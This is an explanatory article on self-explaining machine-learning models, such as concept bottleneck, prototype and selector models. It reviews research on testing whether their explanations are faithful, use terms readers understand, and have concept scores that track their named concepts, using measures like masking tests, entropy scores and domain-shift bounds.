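# Why self-explaining AI models can give unhelpful explanations, and how to test whether an explanation carries information

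## What a self-explaining model is, and what it leaves unsettled

A self-explaining model is a machine-learning model whose architecture makes it produce an explanation as part of making its prediction. For example, a self-explaining model that grades knee x-rays might first score the image for "bone spurs" and "joint space narrowing", then compute the severity of the arthritis from those scores alone. The scores are both the explanation and a step in the calculation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design" as other names for such models.

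The alternative to a self-explaining model is post-hoc explanation, in which a developer trains a model and then applies a separate tool to explain it. The tool might alter the input slightly, record how the output changes, and report which parts of the input seemed to matter. The report approximates the model and can be wrong about it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that explaining black boxes in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice is likely to perpetuate bad practices, and that developers should build interpretable models instead.

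*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates the two approaches with a test. A method is intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the path of the computation, so that modifying them directly changes the output. This test is useful, but it only establishes where a component sits, not whether it means anything to the person looking at it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warned readers to treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim until someone has verified it.

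### The main designs

The field took the word "self-explaining" from *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018). Its design extends linear regression, which multiplies each input feature by a fixed weight and adds the products. Here, a neural network computes new weights for every input, and the features can be learned concepts instead of raw pixels. The explanation of a prediction is the list of concepts with their weights.

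A concept bottleneck model has the form f(g(x)), where g maps an input x to a list of concept scores and the label predictor f maps those scores to a prediction. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built one for knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts and one for photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes, such as wing colour. People had annotated the training data with these concepts. The two parts can be trained independently, with f fitted to the true concepts; in sequence, with f fitted to the scores that g produces; or jointly, with a number λ that sets the weight of concept errors relative to label errors. The joint model lost little or no accuracy compared with an ordinary network. Its error on the x-rays was 0.418, against 0.441 for the ordinary network, and it misclassified 19.9% of the bird photographs, against 17.5%. The independent version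 misclassified 24.0% of them. The design also lets users intervene on individual concepts. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can change that one score and see the new prediction.

*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 100 works on concept bottlenecks, points out that the design assumes the concepts contain everything the input contains about the label. Often they do not. Accuracy then falls, or the developer adds a side channel, which lets the input affect the prediction without passing through the named concepts. A third possible result is leakage, in which a concept score carries information beyond its named concept. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes how the label predictor then relies on that information instead of the concept.

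Prototype models explain by comparison. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares patches of a new image with prototypes, which are patches of training images. It compares them in the network's internal coordinates, not in pixels. The network measures the distance from each patch to each prototype, computes a similarity score for every prototype, and adds up the weighted scores for each class (as described in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, 2020). A user sees the matching patches side by side.

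Selector models split the work between two networks. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), a selector picks words from a text, called the rationale, and a second network makes the prediction from those words alone. The model is trained without any correct rationales to learn from; training penalises prediction error, the number of words picked, and scattered picks. On beer reviews, 96% of the words picked for the appearance rating came from sentences that annotators had marked as about appearance. Lei and colleagues assumed that a short selection is interpretable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola remarked that the method shows which part of the input the model uses but not how the model uses it, since the second network is as complex as any other.

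Finally, a language model can write its reasons in sentences. This group fits the definition least well. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) notes that when a model explains an answer it has already given, the explanation comes from a further computation conditioned on that answer, and this computation is not guaranteed to involve whatever produced the answer. Editing such an explanation cannot change the answer, so the explanation fails the test of Gao and colleagues. Reasons that a model writes before its answer can pass. Still, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour, and in all five model families helped more than explanations by other models.

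### The additive form and its empty cases

The self-explaining neural network of 2018 deserves a closer look, because its formal definition is unusually explicit and still leaves the important part open. In its simplest version the prediction is

f(x) = θ₁(x)·h₁(x) + θ₂(x)·h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)·hₖ(x)

where hᵢ(x) is the score of concept i for the input x, and θᵢ(x) is the weight of that concept for that input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set three aims for it. Explicitness asks that explanations be immediate and understandable. Faithfulness asks that the weights indicate true importance, which they tested by setting a weight to zero and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class dropped. Stability asks that similar inputs get similar explanations. The definition also requires k to be small and each hᵢ to be an "interpretable representation" of the input.

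Now suppose that every hᵢ is constant. For example, an invented bank model has two terms, labelled "income" and "debt", which both score 1 for every applicant. One applicant gets the weights 0.9 and −0.2, for a total of 0.7, and the bank approves the loan. Another gets 0.1 and −0.6, for a total of −0.5, and the bank refuses. The model distinguishes the two applicants only by their weights, which an ordinary deep network computed from the whole application, including the postcode. Swapping the two labels would not change any decisions, even though the explanation looks like a sensible linear model.

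Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola were open about this weakness. With free weights and no further constraints, they wrote, the model is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep neural network, and *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) makes the same point about the unrestricted form. Their remedy is the stability condition. Around every input x₀ there must be a number L such that, for all nearby x,

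‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L·‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

If the scores are constant, the right-hand side is zero, so neither the weights nor the prediction can change between neighbouring inputs. Taken literally, the condition excludes the bank model.

Training enforces this condition only approximately, by adding a penalty, λ·‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖, where J(x) holds the derivatives of the concept scores. If the scores are constant, J(x) is zero and the penalty reduces to λ·‖∇f(x)‖, which only penalizes steepness, could be applied to any network, and is weak if λ is small. Accuracy gives little warning of the problem, since the model scored 99.11% on handwritten digits with no penalty and 98.7% with the heaviest one tried. Where the model learns its concepts, a further penalty discourages constant scores by requiring a decoder to reconstruct the input from them, which it cannot do if the scores are the same for every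 input.

The stability condition does not rule out the reverse of the bank model, in which a single score h₁(x) is the output of a black box and its weight is fixed at 1. Because the weight never changes, the condition holds exactly and the stability penalty is zero. (If training also requires reconstruction, extra scores with weight zero can supply it.) The explanation is then "prediction = 1 × prediction". Only the requirement that the scores be interpretable rules this out, and the framework has no formula for that requirement. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola left it to the application. In their experiments, they displayed the training examples that activate each concept most strongly and described what those examples seemed to share.

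Stability does help make an explanation informative, though. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves this for gradients, the vectors that record how fast a function's output changes with each input feature. If the gradient can change arbitrarily fast from place to place, knowing it at one input reveals nothing about the function's predictions at others, even when the gradient's size is limited. If its rate of change is also limited, the gradient at one input narrows down what the function can do nearby. The theorem concerns post-hoc explanations of tabular data, but it plausibly carries over to stable self-explaining networks, because their weights approximate a gradient with respect to the concept scores. A reader who knows the weights for one input would then learn something about the model's predictions for similar inputs, provided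 the reader knows what the concepts are.

### Faithful, grounded, informative

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and they prefer measuring degrees of faithfulness to classifying methods as faithful or unfaithful. A concept score is grounded if it tracks the presence of the concept it is named after. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used "grounding" differently, to mean that a concept has an immediate meaning for people. A concept can be grounded in their sense without its score being grounded in the sense used here, because people can understand "red wing" even if the score with that label measures something else.

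An explanation is informative if a reader can learn something from it about the model's behaviour that the prediction alone does not reveal. Günther and colleagues formalise this by considering all the functions the model might be, given what the reader already knows. The prediction at one input rules out the functions that disagree with it there, and the explanation rules out those that would have received a different explanation. The explanation is informative if, with some positive probability, the remaining functions can produce fewer patterns of predictions on a random sample of inputs than the functions left by the prediction alone. If the reader knows that the model is linear, one prediction and one gradient determine it completely, but the gradient adds nothing if the reader already knew it. In their limiting case, an explanation that simply repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful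 but useless.

Researchers use mutual information, written I(A;B), to measure how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A, in bits. If half the birds in a collection have red wings, the uncertainty about whether any one bird has them is 1 bit.

- A "red wing" score that is right for 90% of birds of either kind leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so I = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.
- A score that is 1 for every bird leaves the whole bit, so I = 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

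A score that is wrong for every bird still carries the full 1 bit, because anyone who knows it is always wrong can flip it. Mutual information therefore detects missing information, but not whether a score has the wrong name.

### Five separate questions

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, observe that inherent explainability has no consistent definition or test, and *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) objects that the existing definitions do not translate into design principles. Merry and colleagues also distinguish a model that allows for explanation from one that has a verified explanation. Verifying one means asking several things:

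1. Do readers understand the explanation terms?
2. Does each concept score match the term it carries?
3. Does the prediction depend on those scores?
4. Can a reader who has the explanation predict the model's output? (This is simulatability.)
5. Do people make better decisions with the explanation than without it?

A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the next. A radiologist understands the term "bone spur", but the model's score for it may track some other mark that happened to appear alongside bone spurs in the data. Koh and colleagues concede that a model that has learned spurious correlations can reach high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set.

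A model can also score concepts accurately without using those scores to predict the label. Koh and colleagues describe multi-task models, which predict both the concepts and the label directly from the input, so changing a concept score has no effect on the label. On the bird dataset, this design had the lowest error of those they compared, 16.2%, so its accuracy would not reveal the problem. In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained networks that classify graphs to highlight almost the same parts a person would, even though the networks also relied on attributes outside those parts.

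Even when the prediction depends on well-grounded scores, a reader may be unable to use them. The label predictor for the birds is a single linear layer from 112 attributes to 200 species, with 22,400 weights. A printout of all the weights would be an entirely faithful explanation, but hardly anyone could work out a prediction from it. Pinto and Paquette (2025), in *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, note more generally that a sound and complete explanation may still be too complex for its audience.

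A reader who can predict every grade the model will give may still not know which grades are wrong, and they need to know that to make better decisions. Good decisions also don't show that an explanation describes how the model produced its output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is not. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and do better at their task, even though the highlighted words had no part in producing the output.

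## Whether the terms of an explanation mean anything to its readers

A useful term has to refer to something that readers can find in the input, and different readers have to find the same thing. A radiologist who reads "bone spur: 0.9" knows what the score refers to, but other vocabularies are less useful. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) describes LaBo, a concept bottleneck model for images that takes its concepts from a language model. One of its three most heavily weighted concepts for the arctic tern is "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia". The phrase is clear and true, but nobody can check it against a photograph.

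### Where the terms come from

Experts supplied the first vocabularies, such as the clinical concepts in the x-ray model of Koh and colleagues. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) point out that expert annotations are expensive and that most applications lack them. Even an accurate list of familiar terms can lack a word for what the network uses, because it covers only what somebody thought to annotate. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers that form their own features, and compared these with existing human annotations of object parts. One feature responded to ships' masts, which the annotators had not marked. Another responded to the blaze on a dog's face, for which the annotations had the wrong level of detail.

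Many recent models get their terms from a language model instead. For LaBo, Yang and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with requests such as "describe what the axolotl looks like", collected 500 sentences per class, and used a second model to cut them into short phrases. They removed the class names and selected 50 phrases per class, preferring a varied set of phrases that fitted few other classes. They then computed the concept scores with CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image.

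The top three concepts that Yang and colleagues list for various classes contain several kinds of error. Some are true but can't be seen in an image, like "first flown in 1985" for a business jet. "Amazing", for aeroplanes, could apply to anything. For the Barberton daisy, the model relies on "scientific name for the flower is taraxacum officinal", which can't be seen and is also false, since that is the dandelion. The concepts for horses include a "large bed in the back for carrying cargo", and those for railways include a "tramline" that "runs along the length of the court", which comes from tennis. Debole and colleagues note that irrelevant and non-visual concepts like these still affect the decisions of popular models.

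Later language models probably make fewer factual mistakes, but a true statement can still be useless as a visual concept. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to propose concepts for the golden retriever, and the list included "friendly expression" and "athletic build". Concepts written by people can also be unhelpful. Yang and colleagues also built vocabularies for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, from dictionary definitions and Wikipedia sentences. Annotators rated these worse than GPT-3's phrases, and the human-written concepts tended to restate the class name.

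A developer can also let the network form its own features and name them afterwards. In one such method, Discover-then-Name, a sparse autoencoder represents the network's internal activity as a combination of a few unnamed features at a time. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that the method then gives each feature the name whose CLIP representation is closest to it. Every feature therefore gets a name, even if none of the available names fits.

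A name chosen this way is only a hypothesis. Suppose the ten images that most strongly activate a feature all show school buses. "School bus", "yellow" and "row of windows" describe all ten equally well, but they lead to different predictions about other images. A lemon should activate the feature if it means "yellow", and a grey office block should if it means "row of windows". Until someone checks such cases, the name is only known to fit those ten images, and a reader who takes it as the feature's meaning may be badly wrong about how the feature responds to others.

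### Tests of recognition and naming

Before asking whether a feature follows its name, one can ask whether people see anything in common among its examples. Elisha and colleagues tested this with 58 participants, comparing ConEx with two earlier methods, ACE and MCD. All three are post-hoc methods, meaning they extract concepts from a trained network, but the same test would work for any self-explaining model that presents its concepts as example images.

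Each participant saw a test image with one concept highlighted, next to five candidate concepts from the same class, each represented by its ten most typical examples. Participants were asked to pick the candidate that matched the highlighted part, but could pick up to three or abstain. They also marked which candidates they found recognisable and described each of those in one or two words. Each participant judged 15 cases, drawn from five ImageNet classes.

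To compare the descriptions, Elisha and colleagues converted the words into vectors with GloVe, which gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. They computed the cosine similarity between vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Different people's descriptions should be similar when they describe the same concept, but not when they describe different ones.

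| Method | Correct matches | Concepts called recognisable | Similarity, same concept | Similarity, different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% | 0.52 | 0.28 |

ConEx did best on every measure, and its advantages over both rivals were statistically significant. Participants called 62% of MCD's concepts recognisable but matched only 34% of them correctly, so asking people whether they recognise a concept is a poor substitute for making them pick it out. The level of chance is also higher than it looks, because a guesser who is right 20% of the time with one pick will include the right candidate 60% of the time with three.

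The gap between the two similarity columns is more useful than the absolute values, because GloVe also gives similar vectors to words that a reader of explanations would want to tell apart, such as "black" and "white". For ACE, descriptions of the same concept were only 0.07 more alike than descriptions of different concepts, so people's descriptions hardly distinguished one concept from another. For ConEx, the gap was 0.24.

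In a separate exercise, participants rated ConEx's concept sets for ten classes on a ten-point scale. The average ratings were 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for fit with the class. Elisha and colleagues report no ratings of a deliberately bad vocabulary for comparison, so it is hard to know how good these scores are.

### Whether a term is true of the class and visible in the image

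In the ConEx test, participants choose the words. When the model supplies them, people have to judge whether they fit. Yang and colleagues had annotators do this for LaBo, using two measures. These are now mainly of historical interest because they describe GPT-3 and an early version of CLIP. Annotators saw a phrase and ten images, and selected the images with a part or aspect that matched the phrase.

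- Factuality is the share selected when the ten images come from the class that the phrase should describe.
- Groundability is the share selected when the ten images are those that CLIP scores highest for the phrase.

The study covered 100 concepts from each of 11 datasets, with three annotations per concept. Yang and colleagues mixed two control images from other classes in with the ten, and discarded most annotations that selected a control. Average factuality was 24.0% and average groundability was 14.1%, so annotators thought a typical phrase fitted two or three out of ten images of its own class, and one or two of the ten images that the model ranked as the best matches. On a dataset of human actions, the two figures were 37.8% and 8.1%.

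A true phrase can score low on factuality if the images don't show what it describes. A bird's belly may be hidden in most photographs, and some of the datasets consist of tiny, blurred images. This is a weaker explanation for low groundability, because CLIP itself selected the images. Phrases selected at random had better groundability, 22.5%, than those LaBo selected. Yang and colleagues suggest that their procedure favours specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to match. Optimising a vocabulary to tell classes apart can therefore make its terms less meaningful to readers.

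The annotators could also reject a phrase outright. At least two out of three called 4.8% of LaBo's concepts non-visual and 8.0% nonsensical, and said that 10.2% contained words they did not know. These low rates support Yang and colleagues' claim that their concepts are largely understandable and visual, but the 24% figure is hard to reconcile with their claim that the concepts are also largely factual.

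Pairs of annotators agreed 69.8% of the time. If that figure counts individual images, it is unimpressive, because two people who each ticked a random fifth of the images would agree on about 68% of them.

### A score for concept sets that needs no people

LaBo's human evaluation took 477 annotators and cost $2,100. Tapli and colleagues propose a score, "goodness of concepts", that a developer can compute before training anything. It requires only the images, the list of concepts and a vision-language model, which, like CLIP, places images and texts in a shared space. The calculation has five steps:

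1. For each image, compute the cosine similarity between the image and every concept on the list.
2. Standardise the similarities by subtracting their mean over the training data and dividing by their standard deviation.
3. Keep the 100 highest values for the image, so that lists of different lengths have the same maximum score.
4. Turn these values c₁, …, c₁₀₀ into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(cᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ).
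5. Compute the entropy, H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and average it over all images.

Low entropy means a few concepts stand out. Three concepts with standardised values of 2, 0 and 0 have an entropy of 0.67, while three with equal values have an entropy of 1.10, the maximum for three. For 100 concepts, the maximum is ln 100 = 4.605. A second version of the score averages the values over all images of a class before the last three steps, so it measures how selectively the concepts respond to classes.

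Tapli and colleagues compared relevant concepts with terms from a Wikipedia article on Roman law and with random strings of letters. The relevant concepts came from GPT-3 for ImageNet100 (100 of the ImageNet classes) and Places365 (photographs of places), and from human annotations for the CUB birds. With SAIL as the vision-language model, the first version of the score gave:

| Concept set | ImageNet100 | CUB birds | Places365 |
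|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.660 | 4.305 | 3.077 |
| Roman law | 4.504 | 4.491 | 4.505 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.553 | 4.566 |

Each entropy can be converted into the number of equally strong concepts that would produce it. For ImageNet100, that number is about 39 for the relevant concepts, 90 for Roman law and 96 for the random strings. For the birds, the numbers are about 74, 89 and 95, a much smaller contrast, although the relevant concepts are attributes that people had used to describe the birds.

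The separation also depends on the choice of SAIL. Tapli and colleagues repeated the calculation with three other vision-language models, and across all four models and three datasets, Roman law scored better than the relevant concepts in four of the twelve comparisons. With CLIP, for example, it scored better than the bird attributes on bird photographs (4.422 against 4.456, where lower is better). These results do not support their claim of a clear separation throughout.

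List length also affects the score, despite the cutoff in step 3. The top 100 values of a short list spread over a wider range than the top 100 of a long one, which lowers the entropy. If all values were independent draws from one normal distribution, the score would be about 4.42 for a list of 370 (the number of bird attributes) and 4.51 for a list of 2,500 (the number of random strings). The shorter list therefore gives the bird attributes an advantage regardless of what they mean.

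Even a perfect version of this score would measure how selectively a vision-language model responds to a list of texts, and people play no part in that. A list of Latin species names could score very well if the model had learned them, while most readers would understand none of it. Conversely, adding "crimson bill" to a list that already contains "red bill" can raise the entropy, because both respond to the same images, without making either term less clear. The score can help a developer notice an irrelevant list, preferably after trying several vision-language models. (High accuracy is no warning, since some concept bottleneck models classify well even with random strings.)

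### Language models as judges of comprehensibility

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues automate a different part of the human test, checking whether a concept's examples resemble one another. They use DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, to represent the highlighted region of each image. They then measure how similar these regions are across images and subtract the value for a random concept. This method doesn't need annotated parts, but a feature can be consistent even if no reader knows a name for it.

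In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) also test the names of concepts, and make the test part of training. Their text classifier, ECO-Concept, learns 20 concepts without annotations. Each concept distributes attention over the words of a text, and the label depends only on each concept's total attention. After a first round of training, GPT-4o reads ten texts in which a concept is most active, with their attention values, and either summarises the concept or declares it meaningless. GPT-4o-mini then scores words in other texts from 0 to 1 for how well they fit the summary.

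If the summary is good, these marks should match the classifier's own attention. Further training penalizes the squared difference between the two, with more weight on concepts that matter more for the prediction. The target for a meaningless concept is zero everywhere, so training suppresses it. This repeats until the summaries stop changing, which took at most three rounds.

This treats a name as a hypothesis and checks it on new texts, a real improvement on captioning the top examples. Across seven datasets, 60% to 85% of the final concepts had a clear meaning. With only 20 concepts, a difference of five percentage points between methods is one concept.

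A classifier trained using a language model's judgement may only learn to score well with that model, so Sun and colleagues also tested their classifier's concepts on people. Participants saw four texts with highlighted words, three from one concept and one from another, and had to find the odd one out. They were right 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 25% for guessing. With ProtoTEx, an earlier self-explaining model, they were right 35% to 75% of the time. The classifier's lead over Cockatiel, a post-hoc method, was under two percentage points on two of the seven datasets.

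Sun and colleagues also checked the judge directly. People rated their agreement with its summaries at 4.14 to 4.63 out of 5, and with its highlighting at 4.18 to 4.62. These ratings are probably inflated, because participants saw the summary beside the examples, and accepting a plausible summary is easier than arriving at it independently. The free descriptions in the ConEx study are a stricter test. The ratings of highlighting also excluded every concept that the language model had called meaningless.

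### Experts and lay readers

Most of these participants were members of the public recruited online, so their results may not carry over to specialists. LaBo's instructions give "member of the genus lilium and the family liliaceae" as an example of unknown vocabulary, but a botanist would know all of these words.

Replacing technical terms with plain ones can remove the information a reader needs. LaBo's vocabulary for skin lesions is easy to read, but its top concepts for melanoma include "dark brown or black in color", and those for ordinary moles include "dark brown or black color". A patient can understand both phrases without learning why the model chose one diagnosis over the other. A dermatologist would want to know about features that distinguish lesions, such as an irregular pigment network, but few patients know that term.

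Tapli and colleagues argue that concept bottleneck models should let experts supply their own lists of concepts, as when a haematologist defines the features of blood cells. A developer could also prepare a second list for lay readers, but changing the concepts changes the computation, so the second model may make different predictions. A patient who reads the plain version would then be reading about a model the doctor did not use. The developer can avoid this problem by keeping the expert terms and adding a definition and example images to each. Running Elisha and colleagues' matching test on patients would show whether these additions help them understand the terms.

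## Whether a concept score tracks the concept it is named after

A score labelled "yellow belly" may depend on a yellow breast, or on something about the species as a whole. Developers usually check for this with concept accuracy, which Koh and colleagues define as the model's accuracy on each concept, averaged over all concepts. This differs from task accuracy, which concerns only the final label. Concept accuracy can be high even when many of the scores don't track the concepts they are named after.

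### How an ungrounded score can be accurate

A score can be accurate without tracking its concept, most simply when the concept is rare. If 9% of the birds in a collection have yellow bellies, a score that is 0 for every bird is right 91% of the time but contains no information. Debole and colleagues therefore prefer ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives a ROC-AUC of 50%, however rare the concept is.

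ROC-AUC is much less useful when concepts occur together. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 birds have yellow bellies. Of these, 190 also have yellow breasts, and 10 other birds have a yellow breast but no yellow belly. A "yellow belly" score that responds only to the breast is right for 980 birds, and its ROC-AUC is 97%. It is wrong for the 20 birds whose belly and breast differ, which are the only birds for which a reader needs two separate scores. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues state a general theorem that if other concepts correlate strongly enough with a concept, a predictor can get that concept right most of the time from the others alone.

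The CUB bird photographs make it especially easy for a network to predict a concept without seeing it. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) note in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that all training images of one species have the same concept labels. A network that recognises the species from its head can therefore label the belly correctly even when a branch hides it.

### Tests that look at the right part of the image

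Margeloiu and colleagues looked for such failures with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence an output. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird and those for "leg color" missed the leg, although the models had predicted these concepts correctly. This evidence is only suggestive because, as they acknowledged, saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

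It is more direct to change the image and see whether the score moves. Raman and colleagues define the local region of a concept as the smallest set of input features that is enough to determine it, such as the pixels of the tail for "tail colour". A score respects locality if nothing outside this region affects it. They propose three tests, where gⱼ(x) is the score of concept j for image x, between 0 and 1, and k is the number of concepts:

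- **Adversarial changes.** An algorithm searches for the image x′ that is identical to x inside the region of concept j but changes its score the most. The result is (1/k)·Σⱼ max |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|. (Raman and colleagues call this "locality leakage", but it is not leakage in the sense used here.)
- **Comparison with real images.** The formula is the same, but x′ must be another image from the dataset in which concept j has the same true value.
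- **Masking.** The tester covers the region of concept j and measures the average change in its score, then does the same with regions of other concepts that don't overlap it. A grounded score should change a lot in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

For the adversarial test, Raman and colleagues generated images of triangles and squares in which the shape at one position gave no information about the shape at another. Every network they trained had perfect concept accuracy, but changes outside the region containing the shape moved the scores by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 for the deepest networks. An adversary could therefore almost reverse a score without changing the shape it described. This result is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the altered images may not resemble any the model will be given.

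The comparison test avoids unnatural images, but x′ can differ from x inside the region, so the test detects ordinary mistakes as well as failures of locality. Results on the test improved when the training data contained more combinations of concepts. This makes sense because a network can only learn to tell a yellow belly from a yellow breast if it sees birds with one and not the other.

Masking gives the most useful evidence about real photographs. On CUB, covering a concept's own body part changed its score by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. For a model that learned its concepts from CLIP, the changes were 0.053 and 0.052. These values are small partly because most of the 112 attributes are absent from any one bird, and covering a wing that isn't red should not change the score for "red wing". But that doesn't easily explain why the two changes are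 nearly equal. In one example, the "tail colour" prediction stayed the same when the tail was masked, presumably because the network predicted it from the head and body. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes where the concepts are objects such as bowls, the gap was larger, 0.144 against 0.095.

When a bird's tail is hidden, a score of "brown tail: 0.9" is a guess from what such birds usually look like, but a reader will take it as evidence about this bird's tail. Inferring the hidden colour may well still improve accuracy.

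In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2025) masked the relevant parts of an image of a green violetear, a hummingbird, yet several of the affected concept scores rose. Two of the four concept predictions they display became wrong, but the model still named the species correctly. They also propose a score for whether the internal features that support a concept form a coherent group. Three models with almost the same concept accuracy on CUB (0.906 to 0.915) ranged from 0.362 to 0.617 on this score. They say a high score does not establish that the features respond to the right visual evidence, so it can't replace masking.

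### Concepts learned on a different dataset

The training images so far have had concept labels. When there are no such labels, many developers build a post-hoc concept bottleneck model. They freeze a trained network and add a small layer, the concept projection, that converts the network's activations into concept scores. A new label predictor then uses only these scores. Although it is called "post-hoc", the model is self-explaining because it computes its prediction from the concept scores.

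The projection still has to learn the concepts from labelled data. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) analyse the two usual sources of concept labels: a separate dataset that already has them and a vision-language model that writes them. They call a projection "faithful" if it minimises the expected error against the true concepts on the task's own images, which is close to what "grounded" means here.

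A separate dataset can fail even if its labels are perfect. "Striped" means the same thing for a fabric sample and a fish, but the two may produce different activations, so a projection fitted to fabrics may not recognise stripes on fish. Schmalwasser and colleagues apply a bound from the theory of domain adaptation:

error on the task ≤ error on the separate dataset + ½·d + Ω + λ

The term d measures how differently the network represents the two sets of images, Ω accounts for the limited number of samples, and λ is the smallest combined error that any single projection could achieve on both datasets. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat λ as negligible because they assume the concept has the same definition in both datasets. Strictly, this also requires that one simple projection can fit both. Ω is the same for any two datasets of equal size, so if λ is negligible, only d needs to be compared.

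To estimate d, a developer trains a simple classifier to tell from the activations which dataset an image came from. If the classifier's error rate is ε, then d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε). A classifier that guesses at random has ε = 0.5, so d = 0 and the bound adds no penalty. A classifier that is wrong 10% of the time gives d = 1.6 and a penalty of 0.8. A projection with 2% error on the separate dataset could then have up to 82% error on the task, before counting Ω and λ. The bound is far too loose to predict an error rate, but d can be used to rank candidate datasets, and computing it requires no concept labels for the task.

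Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this by classifying images of single objects from Elements, a collection of artificial images of objects with known shapes, colours and textures. They trained projections on four sets of images with correct concept labels, then tried two label predictors on the resulting scores. The first was fitted to the scores, and the second was the correct rule for deriving classes from true concepts, which works only if each score tracks the concept it is named after.

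| Images used to learn the concepts | Concept accuracy on those images | Concept accuracy on the task | Task accuracy, fitted predictor | Task accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Visually different images, such as abstract patterns | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

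The usual checks would show that the last model has 98% concept accuracy on the data it learned from and perfect task accuracy. But with the correct rule in place of the fitted predictor, it classifies only 21% of the images correctly. The fitted predictor can still reach perfect accuracy because it can use any information in the scores, which works even for random projections. The model in the second row has a milder problem. Its concept accuracy on the task is only 70%, but the correct rule still works almost perfectly, so its scores probably rank the images correctly and only the cut-off between "present" and "absent" is wrong.

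Across pairs of these datasets, the correlation between the estimated d and the loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9. Between CUB and Broden, a general collection of images with concept labels, it was above 0.85. Pairs that match a dataset with itself may account for some of the correlation, because both numbers are close to zero for those pairs. The test is still easy to run, and a developer who finds that a simple classifier easily separates the two datasets has reason to doubt the concepts.

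### Errors that follow a pattern

Labelling the task's own images with a vision-language model avoids this shift but introduces wrong labels. How much harm these errors do depends on whether they follow a pattern. For example, two labellers might each be asked whether there is a boat in each of the same 40 photographs, ten of each kind in the table below, and each get 8 wrong.

| Photographs (10 of each) | Boat present? | Labelled "boat", random errors | Labelled "boat", consistent errors |
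|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on water | Yes | 8 | 10 |
| Boat on a trailer | Yes | 8 | 10 |
| Empty lake | No | 2 | 8 |
| Car park | No | 2 | 0 |

Training on the random errors teaches the model that the label usually matches whether a photograph contains a boat. If it gives each kind of photograph its majority label, it gets all 40 right and is more accurate than the labels it was trained on. If it does the same after training on the consistent errors, it labels all ten empty lakes as having a boat.

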